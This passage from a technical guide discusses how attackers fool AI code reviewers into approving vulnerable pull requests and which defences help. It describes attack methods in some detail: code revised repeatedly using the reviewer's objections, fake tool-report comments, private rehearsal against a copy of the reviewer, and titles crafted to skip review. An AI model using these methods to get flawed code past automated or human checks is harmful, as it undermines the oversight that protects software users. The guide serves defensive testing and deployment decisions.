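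An analyser is most useful against persuasion when its findings can block the merge without the reviewer's approval. If the reviewer decides which findings count as confirmed, a false comment can persuade it to dismiss a correct finding.

### Rechecking, root causes and exploits

Text defences and static rules do not stop an attacker who fixes what the reviewer reported but keeps another way in. Gong and colleagues tested five stricter reviewers against the 33 code-revision attacks that had succeeded against Sonnet 5. The attacker again had five rounds and full feedback. Four of these reviewers used Sonnet 5.

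| Reviewer | Attacks still stopped after round 1 | After round 5 | Reviewing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review (original run) | 23 | 0 | $12 |
| Static analysis required | 22 | 20 | $50 |
| Root-cause review | 26 | 23 | $52 |
| Whole change rechecked each round | 28 | 22 | $53 |
| Exploit supplied and run | 30 | 29 | $73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, ordinary prompt | 26 | 18 | $96 |

In root-cause review, the reviewer checks whether a revision prevents the underlying security violation, not just whether it answers the last objection. This helps only if the reviewer identifies the right cause. In jQuery Validation, a library that checks web forms, the attacker had replaced a slow text-matching pattern with another slow one. The reviewer timed the new pattern on a crafted input and rejected it. In msgpackr, a library for encoding data, the real flaw was runaway recursion that crashed the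 program, but the reviewer investigated tampering with built-in objects instead and approved code that still crashed.

Running an exploit stopped the most attacks, but it assumes that the defender already has one. Gong and colleagues treat it as an idealised upper bound. It still failed four times. In url-parse, a library that splits web addresses into parts, the reviewer approved a fix that covered only HTTP addresses, although it had noticed the same behaviour with other kinds of address. In other cases the reviewer used a test for a different flaw instead or lacked the software to run the exploit.

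Teams can keep an exploit for each flaw they have fixed and run it as a test on new changes, though most won't have one for a flaw that nobody has found yet. *When AI Agrees Too Much* points out that putting an old vulnerability back takes an attacker little effort, because the published exploit can be reused. An ordinary build job can run these tests and block the merge if an exploit succeeds, so that a reviewer can't skip or replace a test. The tests will still miss a revision that blocks the original exploit but leaves a different route open.

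The total costs exaggerate the difference in price per review, because a reviewer that keeps rejecting an attack also performs more reviews. Ordinary review took 77 reviews, at about 16 cents each, before all 33 attacks had succeeded. Root-cause review took 128, at about 41 cents each, if every attack it stopped ran for the full five rounds. By the same calculation, Claude Fable 5.1, a more expensive Anthropic model, cost about 81 cents a review. It processed only half as many tokens as root-cause review with Sonnet 5, so the stronger model didn't inspect the code more thoroughly. Gong and colleagues didn't try Fable 5.1 with the root-cause prompt.

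One proposal for saving money is to start with ordinary review and switch to a stricter one when a security risk appears. But in the first round, ordinary review approved ten of the 33 attacks without raising anything that would trigger the switch. Using the stricter review whenever a change touches certain files, such as login code, would avoid relying on ordinary review to detect the risk.

**False alarms.** Gong and colleagues also gave all six reviewers the developers' real fixes for the same 33 flaws. None of the 198 reviews rejected a fix. This shows that the stricter reviewers weren't simply rejecting everything, which makes it better evidence than the other defence studies offer. But each reviewer saw only 33 fixes, and one that wrongly rejects 9% of good changes would have about a 4% chance of approving them all. Finished fixes by a project's own developers may also be easier to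 approve than ordinary contributions.

### Catches that may be luck

The first row of the table has a 0 because Gong and colleagues chose 33 attacks that had already beaten ordinary review, and didn't run ordinary review on them again. Attackers and reviewers both vary from run to run, so some of these attacks would have failed on a second run even without a new defence.

Judging a defence only on cases the attacker had already won can be misleading, as an experiment on reply permissions shows. Letting the attacker argue back made it lose 16 of the 33 cases it had won before, so on those cases alone, this would look like a defence that stops 48% of them. But the attacker also won 19 cases it had not won before.

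When the attacker could edit the pull-request text instead, nine of the 33 attacks failed, and 13 failed when it had both permissions. These runs aren't exact repeats, because the attacker had more to work with, but they suggest that about nine to 16 attacks might fail against an unchanged reviewer. The 29 attacks stopped with a supplied exploit are well above that range. The 20 to 23 stopped by the three other Sonnet 5 defences probably reflect some real improvement, while Fable 5.1's 18 could be mostly luck.

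The ranking among the middle three means little. Root-cause review stopped three more attacks than static analysis. Even if it stopped everything that static analysis did, McNemar's test would give

p = 2 / 2³ = 0.25.

Each of the 33 attacks failed against at least one of the five defences, which Gong and colleagues take as a sign that combining the defences could work. Luck could produce much the same result. If an unchanged reviewer stops 27% to 48% of these attacks on a rerun, five independent reruns would stop 80% to 96% of them at least once.

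Gong and colleagues tested the defences only on the 33 cases where the attacker had beaten ordinary review, and this selection can also hide harm. A stricter reviewer that focuses on the wrong property might approve some of the other 126 cases, where ordinary review had withstood the attack. Root-cause review therefore wouldn't necessarily cut the attacker's successes from 33 to 10 out of 159. Gong and colleagues also didn't test any of the defences against their stronger attacker, which could write text and replies as well as code.

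### Matching defences to the access lists

A deployer can use the two lists, of what an attacker can change and what the attacker can see, to rule out defences meant for a different kind of attacker. The C library's volunteers face strangers who can edit code and text and rehearse on a close copy of the reviewer. If the volunteers removed the text, attackers could still use the code, so the volunteers also need a check on what the code does. If an attacker might have poisoned the model, static analysis and exploit tests have the added advantage of not depending on the model's weights, provided they run as separate jobs that can block a merge.

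| Defence | Attacker's changes it addresses | Changes it leaves open | What the attacker's view does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Comments, pull-request text and claimed author, on some models | Code | Seeing explanations lets the attacker revise comments until they work |
| Withholding pull-request text | Title, description, replies and claimed author | Comments and code | Feedback can't help improve text that never arrives |
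| Stripping comments | Comments | Code, including names and text inside it | Feedback can't help improve comments that never arrive |
| Filtering unverifiable comments | Comments | Code | Untested against an attacker with a copy of the filter |
| Code-only review that can't be overruled | Comments, and pull-request text if removed too | Code | Repeated tries exploit random misses unless the team stores the verdict |
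| Static analysis that can block a merge | Comments, pull-request text, and code that breaks a known rule | Code that no rule covers, and the analyser's settings | The attacker can test drafts on the same analyser |
| Full recheck or root-cause review | Code revised after an objection | Code combined with text and replies (untested) | Tested with full feedback over five rounds, but not with private rehearsal |
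| Exploit tests for past flaws | Code that brings an old flaw back | New flaws, other routes to old ones, and the test settings | Public tests show the attacker which routes they cover |
| Stronger model, same prompt | Code revised after an objection, perhaps | Code combined with text and replies (untested) | The attacker can rent the same model |

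## Testing the reviewer before relying on it

A team can choose defences that suit its attacker and still not know how well they work with its own model and prompt. The warning that made GPT-5.2 harder to fool made Claude Sonnet 4.6 easier to fool. So the team has to test the reviewer as it will run in production, with the same model version, prompt, tools, permissions and defences.

### Building the test set

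The project's own security fixes are a good source of test cases, because reversing one puts the old flaw back. When Melo and colleagues did this, they kept only the fixes that reversed cleanly, and squashed the repository's history so that a reviewer couldn't find the flaw just by comparing commits.

Reversing a fix often makes the flaw easy to spot, because the diff shows a safety check being deleted. Many real flaws come from a check that nobody ever wrote, like the one missing from `is_admin`. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built some of their cases by keeping most of a real security patch and leaving out one of its protections. They also looked for fixes that a later patch had to complete, and used the code as it stood between the two patches. On 14 pull requests that lacked a necessary check, CodeRabbit and the researchers' own reviewer, PRGuard, each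 blocked nine, but PRGuard identified three times as many of the actual vulnerabilities. A test set made only of reversed fixes could fail to show such a difference.

Each vulnerable change needs a partner that contains the complete fix. Suppose a reviewer flags a share q of all changes whether or not they are vulnerable. Its detection rate is q, which could be 97%. The chance that it flags the vulnerable version and passes the fixed one is only

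q × (1 − q),

which is never more than 25%. The share of pairs that the reviewer gets right therefore exposes indiscriminate flagging that a detection rate would hide.

Some public flaws may be in a model's training data, so a team can also test the model on flaws that the team fixed after the model's release or never published. The team should also keep some test cases out of prompt tuning, because a prompt tuned on the test cases will score well on them even if it is no better on other cases.

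### Running the test

1. For each case, write down which flaw the reviewer should find and what would count as finding it. Chen and colleagues fixed these rules before grading, and regraded the affected replies if a rule changed.
2. Submit every vulnerable and fixed version several times under a neutral title and description, and record the clean verdicts.
3. Attack the vulnerable versions with only the powers that the threat model allows. A dependency author who sees nothing gets comments written in advance. A stranger facing the small C library gets code, text, replies and private rehearsal.
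4. If the attacker edits code, run an exploit on every approved version. Gong and colleagues counted an approval as a failed attack if they couldn't confirm that the code was still exploitable.
5. Resubmit the plain vulnerable versions as many times as the attacker was allowed to try. This shows how often persistence would have worked with no deception at all.

The team should run these tests in a private copy of the repository, with credentials that work nowhere else. The test changes contain working flaws, and an attack might take over an agentic reviewer.

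### What counts as a detection

The table shows five invented replies to the pull request that adds `is_admin`, and how three simple scoring rules would treat them.

| Reviewer's reply | Blocks the merge? | Contains "null"? | Names line 3? | Finds the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 3 reads `u->role`, but `u` may be null | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unregistered name will crash the service | Yes | No | No | Yes |
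| Line 3 should log failed attempts | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The function should limit the length of `name` | Yes | No | No | No |
| `u` can't be null, because callers check the name | No | Yes | No | No |

Searching for a keyword takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it would miss the second reply and count the last one as correct. In Thornton's audit of keyword scoring, one of 11 replies without a keyword described the flaw in other words.

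A language model can judge whether a reply describes the right flaw, but the score it gives depends on what it is told to credit. Melo and colleagues' judge gave credit only when a rejection identified the security problem. For out-of-bounds reads, where a program reads past the end of a block of memory, reviewers often said that removing the bounds check would allow such a read but didn't say how an attacker could exploit it. A maintainer who acted on that objection would restore the check and remove the flaw. The low scores for memory flaws may therefore partly reflect how reviewers explained their objections. Chen and colleagues used two model graders that weren't shown which reviewer had written each reply. Two people then settled the graders' disagreements and checked some of their agreements.

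The correct location is useful evidence, but the third reply gives the right line for the wrong reason. There may also be several reasonable places to add a missing check, some outside the diff.

A working exploit proves that approved code is vulnerable, which is essential when the attacker revises the code, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer noticed the flaw in code it blocked. A test of code revision therefore needs a working exploit for approvals and, for rejections, a judgement of whether the reviewer's reply identifies the flaw.

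### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

One of Chen and colleagues' cases was a production pull request that let a user supply the identifier of an earlier run. An existing lookup didn't check that the run belonged to the user's project, so the user could reach another project's data. A reviewer blocked the change, but it objected to how the client displayed secrets. Fixing only the display would have left the data exposed.

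The researchers compared CodeRabbit with PRGuard on 12 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities from production projects. Each blocked 10 of the 12. PRGuard gave a correct diagnosis, backed by evidence from the repository, for all 10 of its blocks, and CodeRabbit did so for 4. The comparison favours PRGuard because it had originally found these vulnerabilities. CodeRabbit's result is still a warning, because a test that checked only the verdict would have counted its other 6 blocks as successes even though they lacked a correct diagnosis backed by evidence.

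Tests of attacks can also mislead when the reviewer blocks flawed code for the wrong reason. Suppose `is_admin` has a null pointer flaw, but the reviewer blocks it because `name` is too long. If a false comment then gets the function approved, the attack has only reversed a block that was right by luck, which doesn't show that it can make the reviewer overlook a flaw it had found. A team should report the attack's success rate both for everything the reviewer blocked and for the cases where it found the right flaw.

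### From attack success to total misses

Of the 125 null-pointer flaws in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's test of comment attacks, the detector VulnLLM-R flagged 113 in the plain code. The attack reversed 103 of those verdicts, so the attack success rate was

103 / 113 = 91.2%.

The detector had already missed 12 flaws, so its total misses under attack were

(12 + 103) / 125 = 115 / 125 = 92%.

In general, if d is the share of flaws caught in plain code and a is the attack success rate among those, then

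total miss rate = 1 − d × (1 − a).

This assumes that the flaws missed in plain code stay missed under attack. The two percentages are close here because the detector started with few misses. A weaker detector might catch only 25 of the 125 flaws and lose five of them under attack. The attack success rate against it would be 20%, which looks far more robust, but it would miss 105 flaws, or 84%. Someone choosing between the two detectors needs both the total miss rate and the attack success rate.

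The reviewer's verdicts also vary from run to run when there is no attack. If each flaw is reviewed only once without the attack, some of the detections counted in the denominator of the attack's success rate will be luck. When the reviewer then misses those flaws in the attacked run, the misses count as successes for the attack even if it had no effect.

### One attempt and the best of many

The 91.2% also comes from an attacker who had many tries. Before any revision, the attacker had ten tailored comments for each flaw, and at least one of the ten reversed VulnLLM-R's detection in 62.8% of cases. If the comments had worked independently, a success rate of about 9.4% for each would have produced that figure, so a high success rate over many tries can come from comments that usually fail.

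A test report should give the attacker's success rate for every number of attempts from one up to the limit in the threat model. If an attacker can rehearse privately, that limit should depend on the attacker's money and time, not on how many reviews the live project allows. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that about ten queries were enough to reverse more than half of each detector's correct verdicts, and 30 were enough to reverse around 90% or more. These attacks used five styles of comment, of which one was a step-by-step analysis and four were kinds of fake tool report. Those five succeeded in 99.1% of the cases where any of the ten styles did, so a team with a small budget could leave out the other five.

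### Comparing the same flaws twice

Some flaws are much easier to find than others, so a team should run both versions of a test on the same set. It can then apply McNemar's exact test, the coin-toss comparison used in the studies of comments and revised code. The result depends only on how many verdicts changed in each direction.

| Verdicts that worsened | Verdicts that improved | p |
|---|---|---|
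| 5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.302 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.041 |

Five changes in the same direction aren't statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, however many flaws the team tested. Ten verdicts that got worse are strong evidence of a real effect if none improved, but weak evidence if five improved.

The test counts flaws, so several attempts on the same flaw should count as one result, such as whether any attempt succeeded. Melo and colleagues' 2,250 pull requests came from only 150 past vulnerabilities, so treating each pull request as an independent case would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

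### What 100 flaws can't rule out

Suppose an attack turns 5% of detections into misses and never improves a verdict. In a test of 100 flaws that the reviewer catches in plain code, McNemar's test needs at least six changed verdicts to reach significance. The chance of seeing six or more is about 38%, so the test would usually fail to detect the effect. If the attack worked on 10% of flaws, the chance would rise to 94%.

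Random variation also makes a net loss harder to detect. Suppose that 15% of verdicts worsen and 10% improve, a net loss of five percentage points. A test of 100 flaws would detect that loss only about one time in eight, and detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 800 flaws, more than most projects have ever fixed. Reviewing each version several times and comparing the majority verdicts would remove some of the random changes, so a team with few flaws to test on should spend its budget on repeated reviews.

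Even if none of 100 detections turned into a miss, the true rate of such misses could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), which matters because a determined attacker needs only one missed flaw.

A confidence interval shows the remaining uncertainty better than a p-value. Gong and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 33 of 159 cases by revising code. With p̂ = 33/159, N = 159 and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

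[p̂ + z²/2N ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N),

which gives 15.2% to 27.7%. A project that tested 20 flaws and lost four would have nearly the same success rate, 20%, but an interval from 8% to 42%. The interval allows only for chance in which cases and outcomes turned up. It doesn't cover a stronger attacker, another model or a project with different kinds of flaw.

### When vulnerable changes are rare

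A test set usually contains as many vulnerable changes as safe ones, but real submissions don't. Take a hypothetical project in which one change in 1,000 is vulnerable. Its reviewer catches 95% of vulnerable changes and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 changes:

| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Passed | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

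Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are real. On a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe changes, the same reviewer's alarms would be right 95% of the time. To make half the alarms real in this project, the team would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

The test set has too few fixed versions to measure a false-alarm rate that low. A team can also run the reviewer on ordinary changes that were merged long ago and caused no trouble. Even 600 of these with no false alarms would show only that the rate is probably below 0.5%. Somebody has to read each alarm, since an old change may contain a flaw that nobody noticed.

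The bottom row of the table assumes that vulnerable changes arrive by accident. Under that assumption, a pass looks very reliable, because only five of the 94,910 passed changes are vulnerable. But an attacker can keep revising a vulnerable change until it passes, and the total miss rate under attack is a better guide for that case.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the configuration the team tested. A new model version can change the clean verdicts and the response to attacks, so the team should repeat the whole test for each new version. The team should also record the exact model identifier with every review, because a supplier may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

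Any change to the prompt also calls for a full retest, even if it only adds a warning. When Wu and Nita-Rotaru added an instruction to distrust comments to VulnLLM-R's prompt, the success rate of the same ten tailored comments rose from 62.8% to 70.8%. On Vul-RAG, the same instruction lowered it from 43.2% to 17.1%.

A new tool may help the reviewer check code, but it also gives the reviewer something else to read or another way to send data out. After adding one, the team should repeat the attack tests and retrace the paths from untrusted text to privileges. If the reviewer gains a permission but its model, prompt and tools stay the same, retracing those paths may be enough. If contributors gain a permission, such as being able to reply to the reviewer, the team needs to include it in the attack tests.

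Between full tests, a team can run a small fixed set of pairs every month to check for unannounced changes in the reviewer. If a set of 30 flaws produces no new misses, the reviewer could still be missing up to about 10% of the flaws it used to detect, so a small set can reveal a large drop in performance but not a gradual decline.

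## Deciding how much authority the reviewer gets

A wrong verdict causes damage only when somebody acts on it. If a team can't make its reviewer much harder to fool, it can still limit the damage by choosing which actions a verdict can trigger.

| Authority | When a hostile change gets merged | Assumptions that change the decision | Assumptions that barely matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a human | The human misses the flaw | Whether people read less carefully after a favourable verdict | Attempt limits and rehearsal, if people do keep reading |
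| Power to block, with human approval still required | The reviewer and the human both miss it | False-alarm rate, who can override a block, whether outsiders can provoke one | Rehearsal, feedback and poisoning, again if people keep reading |
| Approval that counts towards merging | The reviewer passes it, and so do any other required approvers | Number of attempts, rehearsal, feedback, poisoning, who can press the merge button | False alarms, since a person can approve instead |
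| Merging without a human | The reviewer passes it | The same as for a counting approval, plus how fast the team can notice and undo a merge | Whether people trust the verdict too much, since nobody sees it first |

The power to block changes is the safest one to give the reviewer. As long as a human must still approve every change, an attacker who fools the reviewer is in roughly the same position as if there were no reviewer. The attacker can still cause delay, for example by getting a sound security fix blocked, so somebody must be able to override the reviewer. According to Main Branch, a newsletter that covers GitHub, anyone with write access could until recently dismiss a blocking review. Administrators can now choose which people, teams or apps may do so.

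A reviewer that can block merges also stops problems that would be merged if it could only advise. Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a post of 30 November in which GitHub reported on findings from Copilot's review that a separate agent had rated critical. Developers fixed 60% to 76% of these before merging, depending on the service tier, and ignored the rest or marked them as wrong. But 25% to 31% of all Copilot's findings weren't real issues, and an average review contained between one and two findings, so blocking on every finding would delay a lot of good code. Hacktron, which sells security reviews, lets customers choose how severe a finding must be to fail the check, according to its *Get PR review settings*.

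If the reviewer's approval counts toward the approvals a repository requires, whether a human still has to check the change depends on who wrote it. An outside contributor can't merge the change, so a maintainer has to do it and may notice something odd. An employee with write access can merge their own change as soon as the reviewer approves it, if the repository requires only one approval. No other human then checks the code, even if it came from someone who has stolen the employee's account.

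### What GitHub allows

Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let a GitHub Copilot approval count towards the approvals a repository requires, for the file paths they choose. An enterprise can forbid this everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations, which can enable it for all, selected or none of their repositories. If a new commit cancels Copilot's approval, Copilot must review the change again before approving it again.

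A program can also request the reviews. Pipeline Mag's *AI Code Reviewers Can Coach Attackers to Approval* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, dates this to 2 October and links to a GitHub changelog entry on REST and GraphQL, the two interfaces programs use to control GitHub. GitHub's documentation confirms that people can request a review through REST. A script can therefore push a revision, ask for a review, read the objection and start again. If a project has Copilot review every push automatically, a stranger doesn't need permission to request a review.

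Gong and colleagues did not test Copilot, which differs from the two reviewers they used in ways that could help or hurt an attacker. For example, according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot can't see replies to its review comments, which would close one of the three channels that the strongest attacker used. But since August, people have been able to give a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment, and a deployer should check whether that reason reaches the model.

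Copilot's cheapest tier, Lite, now runs four reviewers and publishes a finding only if enough of them agree. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) points out that a bug only one reviewer spots can fall below the threshold. Suppose each of four independent reviewers has a 20% chance of spotting a subtle flaw. At least one will spot it 59% of the time, but at least two will do so only 18% of the time. Voting is a sensible way to reduce false alarms when the reviewers only give advice, but it would be a poor basis for approving code if the approval ignored warnings that lost the vote.

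Copilot can review pull requests from bots, including GitHub's own coding agent. Before enabling approvals, a team should find out whether Copilot can approve that agent's code. If the same model wrote and approved a change, it could miss the same flaw both times.

### What vendors advise about outside contributions

In May, four months before it let Copilot's approvals count toward a repository's required approvals, GitHub published a guide to reviewing code written by AI agents. According to @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), a Japanese report on the guide, GitHub described automated review as a filter to run before human review, not a replacement for it. GitHub also warned against workflows that put pull-request text, issues or commit messages straight into a prompt. A repository that requires one approval and accepts Copilot's goes beyond the advice on human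 review, even though GitHub offers the setting.

Hacktron's *Review a pull request* says that requesting a review through the API requires at least the member role, and that a second request for the same commit returns the existing review. An attacker therefore can't resubmit the same commit in the hope of a more favorable review, though a trivial new commit would get around this.

Customers can also choose which pull requests Hacktron reviews, by author, label, target branch or words in the title. Filtering by title is risky because the submitter writes the title. If a team excludes titles containing "docs", a stranger could avoid review by adding that word to the title of a code change. The team should ensure a skipped review can't count as a pass. A configuration file in the repository overrides the organisation's settings, so that file also needs protection.

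Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, gives its reviewer more authority over its own staff's code. Skidmore's *大規模なAIコードレビューのオーケストレーション*, the Japanese version of a Cloudflare engineering post, describes up to seven specialised reviewers and a coordinating agent that approve clean code and block merges over serious problems. They have handled tens of thousands of internal changes, which is evidence that such a system is practical inside a company. It doesn't show that the system would withstand attacks from outsiders.

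### The risk of several attempts

Suppose the reviewer's approval is enough to merge code, and a determined attacker tries three different flaws. If each has probability p of winning approval, independently of the others, the chance of at least one approval is

1 − (1 − p)³.

GitHub uses the same formula for the opposite purpose, to show how several reviewers improve the chance of catching one bug. The table applies the formula to the success rates that Gong and colleagues measured against Sonnet 5.

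| What the attacker edits | Type of review | Chance per flaw | Chance of at least one approval in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Ordinary | 20.8% | 50% |
| Code | Root-cause | 6.3% (assumed) | 18% |
| Code and pull-request text | Ordinary | 25.8% | 59% |
| Code, pull-request text and replies | Ordinary | 44.0% | 82% |

The 6.3% is based on the assumption that root-cause review would leave 10 successes in 159 and create no new ones, which Gong and colleagues' test on 33 cases can't confirm. Each attempt also allowed five rounds of review, so three attempts could involve 15 reviews.

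Sampling error alone makes the 50% uncertain. The 95% interval around the 20.8% translates into a range of 39% to 62% for three attempts.

Independence is doubtful because the same reviewer checks all three flaws in the same project. If some projects suited the reviewer so well that every attack failed, and every attack worked in the rest, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 20.8%, the same as for one attempt. If half of all projects were immune and attacks on the rest succeeded 41.5% of the time, that chance would be 40%. GitHub similarly found that a given model keeps missing some bugs however many times it reviews the code. An attacker who learns what the reviewer misses could choose later flaws to match and do better than 50%. A maintainer who recognises a failed attack and bans the account would lower the attacker's chance.

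The rates also may not transfer to another project. Gong and colleagues varied the types of flaw on purpose, whereas a real attacker would choose whatever works. Few of their cases were in C, so the benchmark is weak evidence about a C library. The study's attacker also started with a working exploit. All these figures apply only when somebody attacks, so they don't measure a project's yearly risk.

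The formula is still useful for setting a standard. To keep the chance of at least one approval in three independent attempts below 5%, the chance per flaw must be below about 1.7%. To show this with 95% confidence, a team would need to run the attack on about 175 flaws without success. Few projects have that many flaws to test on, so most can't show by testing that a reviewer can safely make approval decisions alone when code may be hostile.

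### The comparison with no review

A reviewer that blocks only half of an attacker's attempts is still better than merging everything unread. Several outlets have reported that many merged changes get little review. For example, ThreatCluster's *AI Code Reviewers Exploited by Image-Based Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) cites a survey in which 73% of merged pull requests in active repositories received no substantive review from a human or a bot.

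The 73% figure comes from the disclosure of Ghostcommit, an attack that hides instructions in an image. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* names the researchers as Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City, and says they examined 6,480 pull requests from 300 of the most active public repositories over 90 days. Pipeline Mag attributes the figure to the same university, so the reports repeat one finding and don't confirm it independently.

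A sample of 6,480 pull requests is about 22 per repository, which seems few for very active projects over three months, so the result may depend on which ones the researchers picked. It also depends on what counts as substantive. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), a study of AI-written pull requests, calls one "silent" if it closes or merges without any comments. A pull request can meet that definition even if a maintainer read it carefully before merging it. The 73% figure is good reason to think that written review is often missing, but it may overstate how much code goes unread.

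The review workload is growing. *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026) reports that the open-source project OpenClaw went from two pull requests a week in December to 3,400 a week in February, and that one contributor opened 106 in a day. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes projects where agents produce more code but one person still reviews it. Ferdous and Shamim (2026) cite industry claims that review agents can handle 80% of open-source pull requests without a human, but say there is limited evidence on how these agents' feedback affects the outcome.

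For accidental flaws, an imperfect reviewer is better than none. GitHub estimates that Copilot finds 57% to 67% of real issues, depending on the tier. GitHub counts an issue as real if other agents or people identified it, so the estimate leaves out issues everyone missed.

Whether an AI reviewer should also approve changes depends on what would happen to those changes without its approval. Its approval adds a check if a maintainer would have merged their own change unread, but removes a human check if a stranger's change would have waited until somebody had time to read it. A change can't harm users while it waits, unless it is a fix they need. The 73% therefore supports adding AI review to changes that people would merge anyway, but it doesn't justify replacing human review of strangers' changes.

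### Whether people look less closely

A person might skim a change after seeing that the AI reviewer approved it. No published experiment seems to have compared how people judge the same pull requests with and without an AI approval, so the size of this effect in code review is unknown. Ryu and colleagues' experiments show that people overlook flaws in an assistant's code, but not that an approval makes them less careful. The AI Now Institute warns that people get used to approving frequent requests, but its warning is about commands, not code. GitHub's figures show that developers often disregard Copilot's warnings, but the same developers might still relax when Copilot gives none.

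A simple calculation shows how much inattention a team could afford. Let h be the share of flaws a human catches alone, a the share the AI reviewer catches, and h′ the share of the remaining flaws that the human catches after seeing a favourable verdict. If the team fixes everything that either finds, together they catch

a + (1 − a)h′,

which beats the human alone only if

h′ > (h − a) / (1 − a).

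If a human alone would catch 70% of flaws and the AI reviewer catches 50%, the human's catch rate on the flaws the AI misses could fall to 40% before the team did worse than the human alone. This assumes that those flaws are no harder for people to find than the others. But if an attacker has tested malicious code against the AI reviewer until it passes, the AI catches none of the attacker's flaws, and any drop in human attention makes the project less safe. The AI's advice can therefore help a team catch more ordinary bugs while making it more vulnerable to a deliberate attack.

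A team that wants an independent human opinion should have the human record a verdict before seeing the model's. Copilot puts its approval assessment in the overview comment of every review, so the team should request Copilot's review after the human has decided. The team can also measure how the assessment affects people by showing it for a random half of its test changes and comparing how many planted flaws they catch with and without it.

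### The public library

The two volunteers who maintain the C library should let the reviewer block strangers' changes but not approve them. Strangers can edit both code and text and practise fooling a close copy of the reviewer, so its approval is weak evidence that their code is safe. For the volunteers' own routine changes, the reviewer's approval can be enough if neither has time to read the other's work, because the likely alternative is no review. This exception should depend on the logged-in account, not on the name in the commit. It also shouldn't pass automatically to a newly promoted maintainer, because the XZ Utils attacker became a maintainer before adding the backdoor.

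The volunteers could allow one automatic review when a pull request opens and one after a revision, with further reviews only when a maintainer asks. This would save money more than it would improve security, because Gong and colleagues' strongest attacker already had 47 of its 70 successes by the second round and 62 by the third. The volunteers also need a daily limit for the whole project, because one person can open many pull requests under several names.

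The reviewer should keep explaining its objections to strangers, because hiding them would do little against anyone who can test submissions privately. But if a finding also applies to code the library has already released, the reviewer should send it privately to the maintainers, because posting it publicly would reveal an unfixed vulnerability.

**Sensitive files.** Both volunteers should read any change to the files that control the project's build, releases or reviews, whoever submits it. These include:

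- build scripts, workflow files and Makefiles
- lockfiles, which fix the versions of dependencies
- AGENTS.md and any other file of instructions to an AI tool
- CODEOWNERS, which names the people who must review particular paths
- binary files, including test data

SafeDep notes that a tool can flag changes to several of these before any submitted code runs. If the volunteers move to Copilot, they should add the `.github/skills` directory, because files there can shape Copilot's reviews (GitHub, 2026).

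### The company repository

The company can give its reviewer somewhat more authority, because it knows which account made each change and can investigate afterwards. For production code, an employee other than the author should still have to approve each change, since an insider or someone using a stolen account could otherwise merge one with only the reviewer's approval. The reviewer can block a change when it reports a serious flaw, and a different employee can override the block by giving a written reason.

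The reviewer's approval can be enough for documentation and for internal tools that have no access to customer data or credentials. The company should list the file paths where this applies, as Copilot's settings allow, so that a new kind of sensitive file needs human approval by default. Changes to the reviewer's settings, login and permission checks, dependencies, and deployment scripts should always go to a person who knows that code.

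Merging without a human makes sense only where another program can check the result. For example, if a change is meant only to reformat code, a build job can confirm that the compiled program is identical before and after. The safety of the merge then depends on that comparison rather than on the reviewer's judgement.

Employees should get full explanations, because nearly all of them are trying to fix their code. The security team should receive a copy of every security finding. After two security rejections of the same change, a security engineer should take over the review. The employee could still revise the change, but a human would be checking for the pattern that Gong and colleagues exploited, in which the reported problem disappears and a related one remains.

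### Withdrawing authority

Both teams should write down in advance what would make them reduce the reviewer's authority, because after an incident there will be pressure to treat it as a one-off.

| What happens | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Someone exploits a flaw in a change that only the reviewer approved | Stop all its approvals and recheck the earlier ones |
| The model, prompt or tools change | Suspend approvals until the new version passes the full test |
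| The monthly test shows more new misses than the team's limit | Return to blocking and advice, then run the full test |
| People override more than half of its blocks | Return to advice until the false-alarm rate falls |
| People catch fewer planted flaws when they see its verdict | Hide the verdict until they have recorded their own |
| A submission takes control of the reviewer | Switch it off and replace every credential it could reach |

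The limit of half is based on judgement rather than measurement. People who routinely override a reviewer are likely to override it even when it is right, so a lower limit would also be reasonable.

An organisation administrator can turn off Copilot's approvals for every repository at once. GitHub didn't say in its announcement what happens to approvals Copilot has already given on open pull requests, so the team should find and dismiss these by hand.
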